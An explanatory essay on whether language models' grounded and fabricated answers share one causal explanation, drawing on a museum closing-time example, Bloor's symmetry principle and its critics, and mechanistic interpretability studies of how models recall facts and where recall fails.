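# Explaining correct and fabricated answers in language models: one causal account or two

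## Grounded and fabricated answers, and what "the same explanation" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it writes an answer one piece at a time, in the same fluent style whether the answer is correct or made up. To explain a particular answer, researchers look for causes in the text the model received, in the data used to train it, and in the calculation that connects the two to the output. Whether correct and made-up answers have the same kind of cause is hard to settle, partly because "the same" can mean several things.

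A language model draws on two sources of information when it answers, its context and its weights. The context is the text the model has at that point, namely the question and any documents that come with it. The weights are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set during training and then stay fixed. They hold everything the model has learnt, and a model's "memory" refers to its weights.

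An answer is grounded when the context, or something the model learnt, supports it and the model produced it because of that support. A fabricated answer is a specific answer that is not stated as true in either the context or the training data. Most are false, but a few are true by luck.

### From a context to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer first cuts the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model has a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, and it places the matching vector at each position in the context.

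The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually dozens. At each position the model keeps a running internal state, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this state and adds to it, in two steps. If x is the state at one position, then:

x′ = x + (output of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP)

Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the larger the share of that position's content the head copies into the current state. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state there by a large matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the state. What it adds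 therefore depends only on its weights and the state already at that position.

After the last layer, the model uses the state at the final position to compute a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks one of the more probable tokens, appends it to the context and runs the calculation again. Models that "reason" before they answer repeat this loop many more times, and the intermediate text they write becomes part of the context for the final answer.

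Suppose the context ends with "The museum closes on Sundays at". The model might give "5" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.25, and spread the rest thinly over other tokens. It admits ignorance through the same calculation, when the first words of a sentence such as "I don't know" score highest. The design has no component that compares an answer with the world.

### One question in five versions

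In each version of the following example, a model is asked when the Fenwick Museum, an imaginary town museum, closes on Sundays, and it answers "5 p.m." The versions differ in what information the model could base its answer on and in when the museum really closes.

| Version | What the model has | Real closing time | True? | Context supports it? | Weights support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | A current leaflet in the context lists 5 p.m. | 5 p.m. | Yes | Yes | No |
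| Memory | No leaflet, but the model learnt the hours from the museum's web page | 5 p.m. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blank | No leaflet, and nothing learnt about the hours | 4 p.m. | No | No | No |
| Old leaflet | Last year's leaflet lists 5 p.m.; the hours have since changed | 4 p.m. | No | Yes | No |
| Lucky guess | No leaflet, and nothing learnt about the hours | 5 p.m. | Yes | No | No |

The old leaflet yields a grounded answer that is false, and the lucky guess is a fabricated answer that is true.

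Every answer depends on the weights, but the weights support "5 p.m." only if the model learnt something about the Fenwick Museum that states or implies that time. In the blank version, the model probably answers five because its training data describe many museums that close at five. That pattern makes the answer likely, but it isn't information about this museum in particular. If the model had replied that museums often close at about five, the reply would have been grounded. The context can also support an answer by implying it. A leaflet that lists six o'clock on weekdays and "one hour earlier on Sundays" supports the answer as well as one that prints the time.

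The table omits the case where the current leaflet is in the context, but the model answers "5 p.m." only because museums usually close then. The answer would be true and supported, but not grounded, because the leaflet played no part in producing it. Changing the closing time in the leaflet to 4 p.m. and asking again might reveal this, but reading the original answer would not.

*Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) uses a similar pair of terms. A model is "faithful" if its evidence entails its output, and "factual" if its output is true. With the old leaflet, a model can be faithful without being factual. Bouyamourn also proves that the usual way of building language models cannot guarantee truth, and the blank version and the lucky guess show why. Both have the same context and weights, so the model does the same calculation and gives "5" the same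 probability. Only the museum's hours differ, and they are not an input. In Bouyamourn's terms, the model picks the most probable text given a training corpus and a prompt, and that choice stays the same whatever the facts are.

Training a model only on true statements would not eliminate fabricated answers, because the model generates sentences that were not in the corpus, and these need not mean the same as any verified sentence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* similarly concludes from a statistical analysis of training that errors arise even when the data contain none.

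The proof holds the corpus and the prompt fixed while the facts vary, but in practice the corpus tends to vary with the facts. The museum's web page lists 5 p.m. because the museum closes at five. If it closed at four, the page would probably list four, and so would a model that had learnt from it. Bouyamourn's theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that the answer matches the fact, but the link between them can still be fairly dependable when the model has learnt from text that states the fact.

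### Three ways for a referent to be present

The referent of an answer is the thing the answer is about, in this case the museum. People who call a referent "present" or "absent" may mean in the context, in the training data or in the world, and these vary independently. A museum that opened last week exists, though no training data describe it. A museum that burnt down decades ago no longer exists, but the training data may describe it at length. If a novel includes a leaflet for an invented museum and that leaflet is in the context, the context can describe the museum in detail although it has never existed, and "5 p.m." can be the right answer to a question about the novel.

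The question names the Fenwick Museum in all five versions, but in three of them the context contains nothing else about it, and a name alone is not a description. Even a description of the museum doesn't always include the fact in question. A model may have learnt who designed the building and what hangs in it, but not the fact about Sundays needed to answer the question.

Bouyamourn uses "referent" differently, to mean the state of affairs that a sentence describes, such as the museum closing at five on Sundays. In this sense, even a false sentence has a referent, but the state of affairs it describes is not the case. If the referent is instead the museum itself, a wrong answer about a real museum has a referent and an answer about a museum that never existed does not, so the two may need separate explanations.

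The museum's existence can affect the answer only through the model's training data or context, and search results are part of the context.

### What "hallucination" covers, and how often it happens

Research papers use "hallucination" for most of these failures. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report a broad usage that covers any fluent output that is factually incorrect, unsupported or unfaithful to the context. Bouyamourn separates "intrinsic" hallucinations, which conflict with the input, from "extrinsic" ones, which conflict with the facts. Whether a particular answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the definition. "5 p.m." from the old leaflet is a hallucination if the test is truth, but not if the test is agreement with the supplied text. If a model ignored the leaflet and correctly recalled 4 p.m., its answer would be a hallucination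 only by the second test. The lucky guess is true but unsupported, so it counts as a hallucination if the test is support.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. This regularly updated benchmark judges answers by whether they are true. Its questions ask for short, exact facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no documents or tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident, since abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted.

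The current edition, v1.1, has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with those it had made public, so scores from the first edition are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

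incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is thus the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate also depends on the effort setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort.

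A model can have a high rate and still get most questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort gets 58% of the questions right and answers 11% of the remaining 42% wrongly, which is fewer than five wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, gets 79% right at its maximum setting. Its net score, correct answers minus incorrect ones per hundred questions, is 67, so it answers about 12 questions in every hundred wrongly, more than half of the 21 it fails to get right.

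The rate is limited evidence about causes. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer, so the fraction excludes it. A wrong answer that the model learnt from a mistaken web page counts the same as one with no source.

### Same method, same mechanism, same explanation

The claim that correct and fabricated answers have the same explanation could mean that one method of explanation works for both, that one mechanism inside the model produces both, or that one explanation is true of both.

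The museum example shows how the claim about method can hold while the other two fail. Suppose the method is intervention, which means changing one part of the input, or of the model's internal activity, and measuring how the output changes. The first edit, possible only in the leaflet version, changes the hour on the leaflet from 5 to 4. The second replaces the museum's name, wherever it occurs, with a name that is not in the model's training data. In the leaflet version, the first edit should change the answer to "4 p.m." and the second should have little effect. In the memory version, the new name should lower the probability of "5" to whatever the model gives for museums in general. In the blank version, the new name should change almost nothing, because the model's answer was already based on museums in general.

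The experimenter used the same method each time but got different explanations. The model answered "5 p.m." because the leaflet listed it, because it had learnt this museum's hours, or because museums tend to close at five and nothing more specific outweighed that tendency. The mechanisms also differ, at least between the leaflet and memory versions. With a leaflet, attention heads have to carry the hour from its position on the leaflet to the position where the answer begins. Without one, the hour has to come from the weights because the context doesn't contain it.

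Whether two answers share a mechanism depends on how closely one looks. All five versions share one in the coarse sense that the same layers run in the same order and produce a probability, but no two prompts share one if every computed number has to match. The claim is worth arguing about at a level in between, where one compares which components supply the information that determines the answer. Even at that level, differences in mechanism need not match the difference between true and false answers. The current leaflet and the old one should engage the same mechanism, and the blank version and the lucky guess certainly do. The leaflet and memory versions do not, although both are true and grounded.

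False answers can also differ from one another. Hu and colleagues asked whether models that answer wrongly lack the relevant knowledge or have it and don't use it. They wrote biographical paragraphs that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose between the two. They also asked separate questions to check whether the models could supply the relevant facts about each scientist. Across 2,925 questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time in the setting that gave only the candidates' names. Many of the errors came from models that answered the separate questions correctly.

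A second test used 500 questions about everyday choices, like a puzzle the same researchers discuss: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should one walk or drive? Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The four models made between 18 and 182 mistakes on the test. In the museum example, a model might similarly have learnt both the weekday and the Sunday hours and still answer "6 p.m." because the weekday hour appears far more often in its training data. That answer would be fabricated even though the model had learnt the right one. Hu and colleagues' behavioural evidence shows that the models could produce the relevant facts when asked for them separately, but it does not show which internal process led to the wrong choice.

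The claim about explanation also depends on what is being explained. The question "Why did the model answer 5 p.m.?" has the same answer for the old leaflet and the current one, which is that the leaflet listed that hour. The question "Why was the answer wrong?" arises only for the old leaflet, and explaining the error requires mentioning that the museum changed its hours, which examining the model would not reveal. Under the sociologist David Bloor's symmetry principle, the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. This is weaker than requiring a single explanation for both, since two different causes can be of the same type.

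## Explaining true and false beliefs by the same types of cause

Bloor proposed the symmetry principle in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), a book about how sociologists should study science. Earlier sociologists had mostly studied scientific failures. To explain why so many people in the nineteenth century believed in phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character, they looked for bias or for political and economic interests. They thought a successful theory needed little explanation because its supporters had simply discovered a fact of nature.

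Bloor wanted sociologists to treat true and false beliefs in the same way, and named this approach the strong programme. Iseda's *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* sets out its four tenets, largely in Bloor's words. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs, including causes that are not social. They should be impartial, explaining both true and false beliefs, and both rational and irrational ones. Their explanations should be symmetrical, so that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". Finally, the programme should be reflexive, which means it also applies to sociology. Otherwise, according to the summary in Dallas Baptist University's *Post-Kuhnian Models of the Practice of Science*, sociology would be a counterexample to its own theories.

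A historian can explain both true and false beliefs (impartiality) without explaining them by the same types of cause (symmetry), for example by attributing false beliefs to bias and true ones to evidence.

The symmetry principle allows that some beliefs are better than others. Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that critics had mistaken a call for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs for a claim that they are equally valid. The principle even presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false, since otherwise there would be nothing to treat symmetrically.

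### A weak and a strong reading

Bloor supported the principle by comparing sociology with mechanics, which deals with both bridges that stand and bridges that fall. Engineers use the same science in both cases, working out the load on each part and how much that part can bear.

Bloor asked only for the same *types* of cause, so the particular causes of true and false beliefs can differ. Load and strength explain both why one bridge stands, with girders thick enough for its traffic, and why another falls after rust has thinned its girders. The bridge analogy therefore supports a weak reading of the principle, on which the same family of concepts explains true and false beliefs. On a strong reading, a true belief and a false one can have the same particular causes.

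The strong reading fails for bridges, because two bridges that matched in every girder, rivet and load would either both stand or both fall. Beliefs are different because their truth depends on what they are about as well as on what produced them.

An Ames room shows how the same types of cause can produce both true and false beliefs. Its back wall slants away from the viewer, but through a peephole it looks like an ordinary room with square corners. Suppose one person looks into an ordinary room and another looks through the peephole of an Ames room. The same pattern of light reaches both, and their visual systems process it in the same way. Both come to believe that the room has square corners, but only the first person is right. Similarly, a friend who trusts an angler will believe the angler's story about catching an enormous trout, whether it is true or made up.

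In these cases, the two beliefs have identical near causes (the light or words that arrive and what the mind does with them), but their earlier causes differ. A straight wall reflected the light in one room and a slanted wall reflected it in the other, and a real fish was among the causes of only one of the two fishing stories.

In *Realism and the strong program*, the philosopher Tim Lewens (2005) argues that even a scientific realist, someone who holds that science describes a world independent of our beliefs, can accept strong forms of symmetry. He bases this on an externalist theory of knowledge, in which whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer has no access to, such as how often the method behind it gives true results. Looking is a good way to learn the shape of a room because most rooms have square corners. Someone who looks into an ordinary room and someone who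 looks into a distorted room that appears square both use this method, but the second is unlucky and forms a false belief. In the same way, reading a museum's own leaflet is a good way to learn its hours, even if a particular leaflet is out of date.

### When the world drops out of the explanation

Even if a true belief and a false one share their immediate causes, the world may still help explain them. According to Iseda, the sociologist Harry Collins treats symmetry as a rule of method, under which sociologists should proceed as if the natural world had no influence on what people perceive. Bloor does not go so far, and told Briatte that it is indefensible to read the strong programme as a denial that evidence influences scientists.

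In 1999, however, Bloor argued that the object of a belief can be left out of the explanation even though it acts on the believer. His example was an early twentieth-century dispute between two physicists, Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft, who both measured the electric charge on tiny droplets or particles. Millikan concluded that charge comes in whole multiples of the electron's charge. Ehrenhaft reported smaller charges and rejected that conclusion. If Millikan was right, electrons were present in both laboratories and helped cause both physicists' beliefs. Bloor reasoned that the electron therefore cannot explain why the two disagreed.

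This is correct about the question Bloor asked, which was why Millikan believed in the unit of charge *and Ehrenhaft did not*. That question calls for a contrastive explanation, an account of why one thing happened rather than a stated alternative. According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, a good contrastive explanation names a cause of the first thing that has no counterpart in the history of the second. Electrons were present in Ehrenhaft's laboratory too, so they do not qualify.

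Millikan's measurements clustered around whole multiples of one value, rather than spreading evenly, because the droplets gained and lost whole electrons. The electron therefore explains this contrast, although it does not explain the disagreement. One of Lewens's disagreements with Bloor's Edinburgh School is over its restriction of the contrasts that an explanation may address.

The object can also be a cause of one belief but not the other. If Bigfoot lived in one particular forest, a hiker there might see it and come to believe it exists. A second hiker, a thousand miles away, might form the same belief after seeing a man in a costume. Bigfoot would help explain the first hiker's belief but not the second's, even though both saw much the same shape between the trees.

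Joseph Weber reported in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, which are ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists could not repeat the result, and by 1975 they agreed that something had been wrong with his experiment. Collins interviewed the physicists and, as Iseda relates, found that their judgements had depended partly on experimenters' personalities, reputations and nationalities. Allan Franklin, a critic of Collins, gave technical reasons instead. He argued that Weber had made an error in analysing the data, and that the replications failed even when other physicists used Weber's type of algorithm. Whichever of them is right, gravitational waves do not explain why Weber reported a signal and the others did not.

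In 2015, much larger detectors in the United States recorded a wave from two merging black holes. Any explanation of why physicists believe that this wave passed through the Earth has to mention the wave. Otherwise, the types of cause are much the same as in 1969: a detector, a method of analysis, and judgements about whom to trust. The two reports therefore satisfy weak symmetry but not strong symmetry.

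Iseda accepts that rational and irrational beliefs need the same type of explanation, but treats this as a basis for comparing them. Sociologists who find a country with an unusually low crime rate try to explain why it differs from other countries, and Iseda wants them to do the same for the unusual success of science. If this is right, then even after finding that correct and fabricated answers have the same types of cause, one would still have to explain why the model was right in one case and not in the other.

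The museum example also has several contrasts in it. Suppose a model has the current leaflet, and answers "5 p.m." because the leaflet lists that hour:

| Question | Answer | Does the museum's closing time appear in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why "5 p.m." rather than "4 p.m."? | The leaflet lists five. | No |
| Why does the leaflet list five rather than four? | The museum closed at five when the leaflet went to press. | Yes |
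| Why is the answer true rather than false? | The leaflet lists five and the museum still closes at five. | Yes |

Examining the model and its context would answer only the question in the first row, so it can't show why an answer is right or wrong.

### Laudan's argument from reasons

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, attacked the strong programme in 1984. He found it hard to take seriously the claim that most philosophers had thought of true beliefs as uncaused. Many of them denied that true or rational beliefs have *social* causes, but not all causes are social. Someone who explains a true belief by evidence and a false one by bias is still giving causes for both, and rejects only symmetry, the requirement that the same types of cause explain both.

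Laudan also divided the symmetry principle into separate claims, which Feher (1996) lists. Epistemic symmetry is about true and false beliefs, rational symmetry about rational and irrational ones, and pragmatic symmetry about successful and unsuccessful ones. The division matters for language models because "grounded" is closer to "rational" than to "true". An answer can be supported but false, like the one from the old leaflet, or true but unsupported, like the lucky guess. Epistemic symmetry could therefore hold for a model even if its grounded and fabricated answers had quite different causes.

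Laudan begins his case against rational symmetry by defining a belief as rational if the believer can give reasons for it and had those reasons before adopting it. On his account, we explain a rational belief by citing those reasons and the thinking that led to it. An irrational belief has no such reasons, so we have to explain it by another type of cause, such as a social one. The parallel argument about language models would be that a grounded answer is based on a leaflet or a learnt fact, while a fabricated answer is based on neither and so must have another type of cause.

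Bloor replied in the same volume. In a passage that Feher quotes, he objected that Laudan's notion of rationality changes during the argument, from a description of how someone reasons to a judgment of whether the reasoning is good, and from a property of individuals to a property of groups.

Feher also thinks it is a mistake to treat irrational beliefs as if people held them for no reason. The philosopher W. H. Newton-Smith imagined someone who believes that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. This person had a reason before forming the belief. If Laudan calls the belief rational, hardly any belief will count as irrational, since even people with bizarre beliefs usually offer reasons for them. If he calls it irrational because the reason is bad, then reasons explain irrational beliefs too. In both cases, rational and irrational beliefs have the same type of cause, namely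 reasons. Feher calls this a strange mirror image of Bloor's principle, because Laudan's own argument leads to a form of symmetry.

The same mistake is easy to make about fabricated answers. In the blank version of the museum example, the model's answer still comes from its training data, in which museums often close at five. That pattern is a better reason than the seven virtues. Recalled and fabricated answers can therefore both come from patterns in the training data, so weak symmetry still holds.

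Part of Laudan's point also holds. A different closing time on the museum's web page would have changed the recalled answer but not the one in the blank version. Whether the two answers have different types of cause or only different particular causes depends on how broadly the types are defined, and neither Bloor nor Laudan gives a rule for deciding that.

Feher's last argument concerns Johannes Kepler's belief that the Moon's attraction causes the tides. Galileo rejected the idea as occult, but physicists now side with Kepler. If rational and irrational beliefs needed different types of explanation, the right explanation of Kepler's belief would have changed as scientists changed their minds about it, although nothing about how he arrived at it had changed. The argument succeeds against anyone who judges rationality by present standards, but not against Laudan's original definition, which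 refers only to the reasons Kepler had at the time.

Lewens holds that appropriate standards of rationality may differ between periods and communities, but that a belief is not rational merely because the believer's community accepts it as rational. On an externalist view, a whole community can approve of a method that rarely leads to the truth.

### Working mechanisms and broken ones

A bridge that falls has failed to do what its builders meant it to do. Philosophers of biology have asked whether a failure such as a disease has its own mechanism or is only the breakdown of a mechanism for something else.

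Whether correct and fabricated answers need one causal account or two depends partly on what a mechanism is. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on Carl Craver and other philosophers of mechanisms to describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that together they produce or maintain some phenomenon. This definition doesn't require the phenomenon to be useful or healthy, so there could be a mechanism that produces fabricated answers.

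Garson (2012), in *Broken Mechanisms*, defends a narrower sense of "mechanism", common in biology and medicine, in which a mechanism always serves a function. This is why mechanisms can break, and why there are no mechanisms "for" pathology. The heart has a mechanism for pumping blood, and heart disease occurs when something disrupts it. A doctor explains the disease by describing how the heart normally works and what has gone wrong.

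If this sense applies to language models, there is no mechanism for hallucination, and one should explain a fabricated answer by finding the part of the question-answering mechanism that failed. To identify a failure, one first has to decide what the mechanism is for. Answering "5 p.m." in the blank version is a success if the mechanism's function is to continue text in line with the training data, but a failure if its function is to give correct answers.

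A mechanism can fail without being broken. A healthy heart cannot keep up blood pressure in someone who has lost too much blood. In the case of the old leaflet, too, a working mechanism received bad input. *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science* (Van Eck, 2015) extends mechanistic explanation to engineering, including the malfunctions of technical systems, and separates a component's behaviour function from its effect function. In the museum example, the behaviour of certain attention heads is to carry the hour from the leaflet to the answer, and the effect the user wants is a correct closing time. With the old leaflet, the heads behave normally but don't produce that effect.

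Garson argues in *Putting History Back into Mechanisms* that whether something is a mechanism also depends on its past. If an exact double of a person came into existence by chance, its heart would pump blood but would not have a mechanism for pumping, because it would lack the right history. The definition of a grounded answer has a similar consequence. If randomly generated numbers happened to match a trained model's weights exactly, the copy would give the same answers as the trained model, including the museum's hours, but it would have learnt nothing. Its answer about the museum would not be grounded, although every step of the calculation would be the same. A researcher who looks only at the calculation can identify a mechanism in Williams and colleagues' sense, but not in Garson's.

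Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what calculations a trained model carries out, mostly use the broader sense, but failures are still useful to them as evidence. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) criticises the divide-and-conquer strategy common in research on explaining AI because the strategy does not show how a trained system works as a whole. The paper recommends the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover how an organism's parts function together. Williams and colleagues suggest, more specifically, mapping the cases in which a model's behaviour breaks down, because different algorithms can give the same correct answers and fail in different places. Researchers would then study errors to find out how a model gets things right, which is close to what Bloor admired in mechanics.

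Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the explanations that the field seeks by four conditions. Such an explanation is about the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things that really exist in the network, traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and is falsifiable. None of the conditions concerns whether the output is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count an explanation as faithful only to the extent that its intermediate steps, and not just its output, correspond to the model's. "The model copied the hour from the leaflet" and "the model guessed the usual hour" both predict "5 p.m.", but they describe different steps, so at most one is faithful.

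Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three requirements for a pattern of activity inside a network to represent something. In the museum example, suppose a pattern might represent the closing time on the leaflet. First, the pattern must carry information about that time, so that a simple program could be trained to read the time off it. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the answers worse. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent the time. To check this, an experimenter records the pattern while the model reads a leaflet that lists four o'clock, and inserts it while the model reads one that lists five. If the pattern represents the time, the model should now tend to answer "4 p.m."

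The last requirement gives the test a kind of symmetry, because a pattern represents the hour only if the rest of the model would use it in the same way when it is wrong. Whether the pattern is wrong depends on what it is about. With the old leaflet, it correctly represents what the leaflet lists but misrepresents when the museum closes. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the activity inside the model, from its content, the outside condition it represents. In their terms, the vehicle is the same for the old leaflet and the current one, but the content is accurate only for the current one.

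### The changed closing time

The old leaflet example becomes a stricter argument if we follow a single leaflet over time. The Fenwick Museum prints a leaflet saying that it closes at 5 p.m. on Sundays, which is correct at the time. On Friday a visitor gives the leaflet to a model and asks when the museum closes on Sundays. The model answers "5 p.m.", which is true. On Saturday the museum changes its Sunday closing time to 4 p.m. That evening the visitor sends the same model exactly the same text and gets the same answer, which is now false.

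As with the lucky guess, the museum's closing time is not an input to the model's calculation, so the probabilities stay the same when the closing time changes. If the program also makes the same random choices when it picks tokens, it gives the same answer, and only the truth of that answer changes.

The argument requires the two contexts to match exactly. Many chat programs add the date to the context, so the tokens differ between Friday and Saturday. A program that searches the web might find the new hours, which would change the context and probably the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a model from the system that contains it, and the argument is about the model. The argument extends to a whole system only if that system receives no information about the change.

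Within these limits, the argument proves that a true answer and a false one can have all their causes in common, both in the model and in its context. This is strong symmetry, and the shared causes extend further back here than in the Ames room. Both answers trace back to the museum's old closing time, which caused the leaflet to list five. They differ in truth only because of a decision the museum made after the leaflet was printed. So no lie detector or truth detector that examines only the tokens, the weights and the activity inside the model can sort every true answer from every false one, because it would receive identical data on Friday and Saturday.

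A detector could still do much better than chance, since most false answers may not be of this kind. Nor does the argument show that fabricated answers have the same causes as grounded ones, because both answers in it are grounded. Other pairs of answers, all of them "5 p.m." and in each case one true and one false, give different results:

| Pair of answers | Same tokens and weights? | Did the museum's closing time help to cause the "5"? |
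|---|---|---|
| One leaflet, before and after the change | Yes | For both |
| A correct leaflet and a misprinted one | Yes | Only for the correct leaflet |
| A lucky guess and an unlucky one | Yes | For neither |
| A correct leaflet and an unlucky guess | No | Only for the leaflet |

In the misprint case, the museum closes at four, but the printer typed five by mistake. The model does the same thing with both leaflets, and the difference lies earlier in the causal chain, as it does with the two hikers and Bigfoot. Disjunctivist philosophers, who hold that perceiving a thing and hallucinating it are different kinds of mental event, would add that identical immediate causes don't guarantee the same kind of state.

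Only the last pair compares a grounded answer with a fabricated one, and it is the only pair in which the tokens differ. A grounded answer and a fabricated one must differ in their context, in what the model learnt or in how the model produced them. What the museum does can change whether an answer is true without changing any of these, but it cannot change whether the answer is grounded. A researcher with complete access to the model, its context and its training data would therefore have, in principle, the information needed to tell a grounded answer from a fabricated one. This leaves open whether the difference is large enough to find in practice, and whether the two kinds of answer come from separate mechanisms or from one mechanism working on different material.

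## How a fact is recalled from the weights, and how the same route produces errors

When a model answers from memory, the context contains little more than the question, so the fact has to come from the weights. Researchers first traced the steps that produce correct answers, then looked for the same steps in wrong ones. Some wrong answers go through all the same steps as correct ones, while others draw on almost nothing the model has learnt about the subject of the question.

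### Three stages of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced recall in two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only those that the model completed correctly. Each prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (who owns it), and the model must supply the attribute (Apple).

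Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, summarise the resulting account in three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model adds what it has learnt about the subject to the state at the subject's last token.
2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry this information to the last position in the prompt, where the answer will begin.
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the question asks for.

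Geva and colleagues divide the steps slightly differently. In their second step, the relation reaches the last position, before the information about the subject does. In the museum example, the state at "Fenwick Museum" would first gather what the model has learnt about the museum, such as its architect, its paintings and its hours. The words "closes on Sundays" would then determine which of these the model extracts.

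To study the first stage, Geva and colleagues converted the state at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores, which a model normally does only after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Zeroing the output of the early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing the output of the attention heads cut it by less than 30%. The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about the subject.

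For the second stage, they blocked attention from the last position to the subject's tokens in several neighbouring layers, so that it could copy nothing from them, and let the rest of the calculation run as usual. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, mostly in earlier layers.

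Evidence for the third stage comes from what the attention heads add at the last position. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, this contribution alone gave the final answer the highest score in at least one layer. The share fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads did not simply copy the top entry.

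Researchers also corrupt internal states by adding random noise or inserting states from a different prompt. This tests whether the rest of the calculation depends on the corrupted states, whereas blocking attention tests whether information travels between two positions.

Newer studies support this general account but complicate the details. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are central in GPT-type models, but finds that attention layers matter more in Qwen models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For example, with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process Merkel's name and gave the other layers the states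 from the same prompt about Bill Gates. LLaMA 3.1 8B needed about six layers on average and Qwen3 8B about eight, often with gaps between them.

For more than 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second, deeper set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. It is unclear whether the models use these backup layers in normal operation. But if disabling the main path causes a backup to take over, the answer will hardly change, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the main path did nothing. Disabling a path therefore gives stronger evidence about its role when the answer changes a lot than when it hardly changes.

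### Two places where recall can fail

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked which stage goes wrong when a model makes an error. They gave about 80,000 short factual prompts to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J, and counted an answer as a hallucination if its first token was wrong.

They then checked whether the correct answer had ever ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If it hadn't, they called the error an enrichment hallucination, because the model had retrieved too little about the subject. If it had, they called the error an extraction hallucination, because the later attention heads had failed to select an answer that was available.

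| Model | Prompts answered correctly | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The 1% cut-off is arbitrary, so Yu and colleagues tested the division with an intervention. They added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the cases where the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They then exchanged the outputs of individual components between the original run and the noisy one. The largest effects came from exchanging the lower MLPs at the subject for enrichment errors, and the upper attention heads just before the answer for extraction errors.

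The two classes also differ in ways that do not depend on the cut-off. In extraction errors, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one (1.69 against 1.17, measured by how closely their input vectors align). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker (0.81 and 0.47). Extraction errors were also easier to undo with noise, which fits the idea that the model had come close to choosing the right answer. Yu and colleagues say that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the average entropy they report, which is higher when a model is less certain, was slightly lower for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76).

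This classification is based on what happened to the right answer and doesn't identify the source of the wrong one. A model that never learnt the Fenwick Museum's Sunday closing time might answer "5 p.m." because it learnt that the museum closes at five on weekdays, or that museums generally close at five. Both would be enrichment errors, but only the first depends on something the model learnt about this museum.

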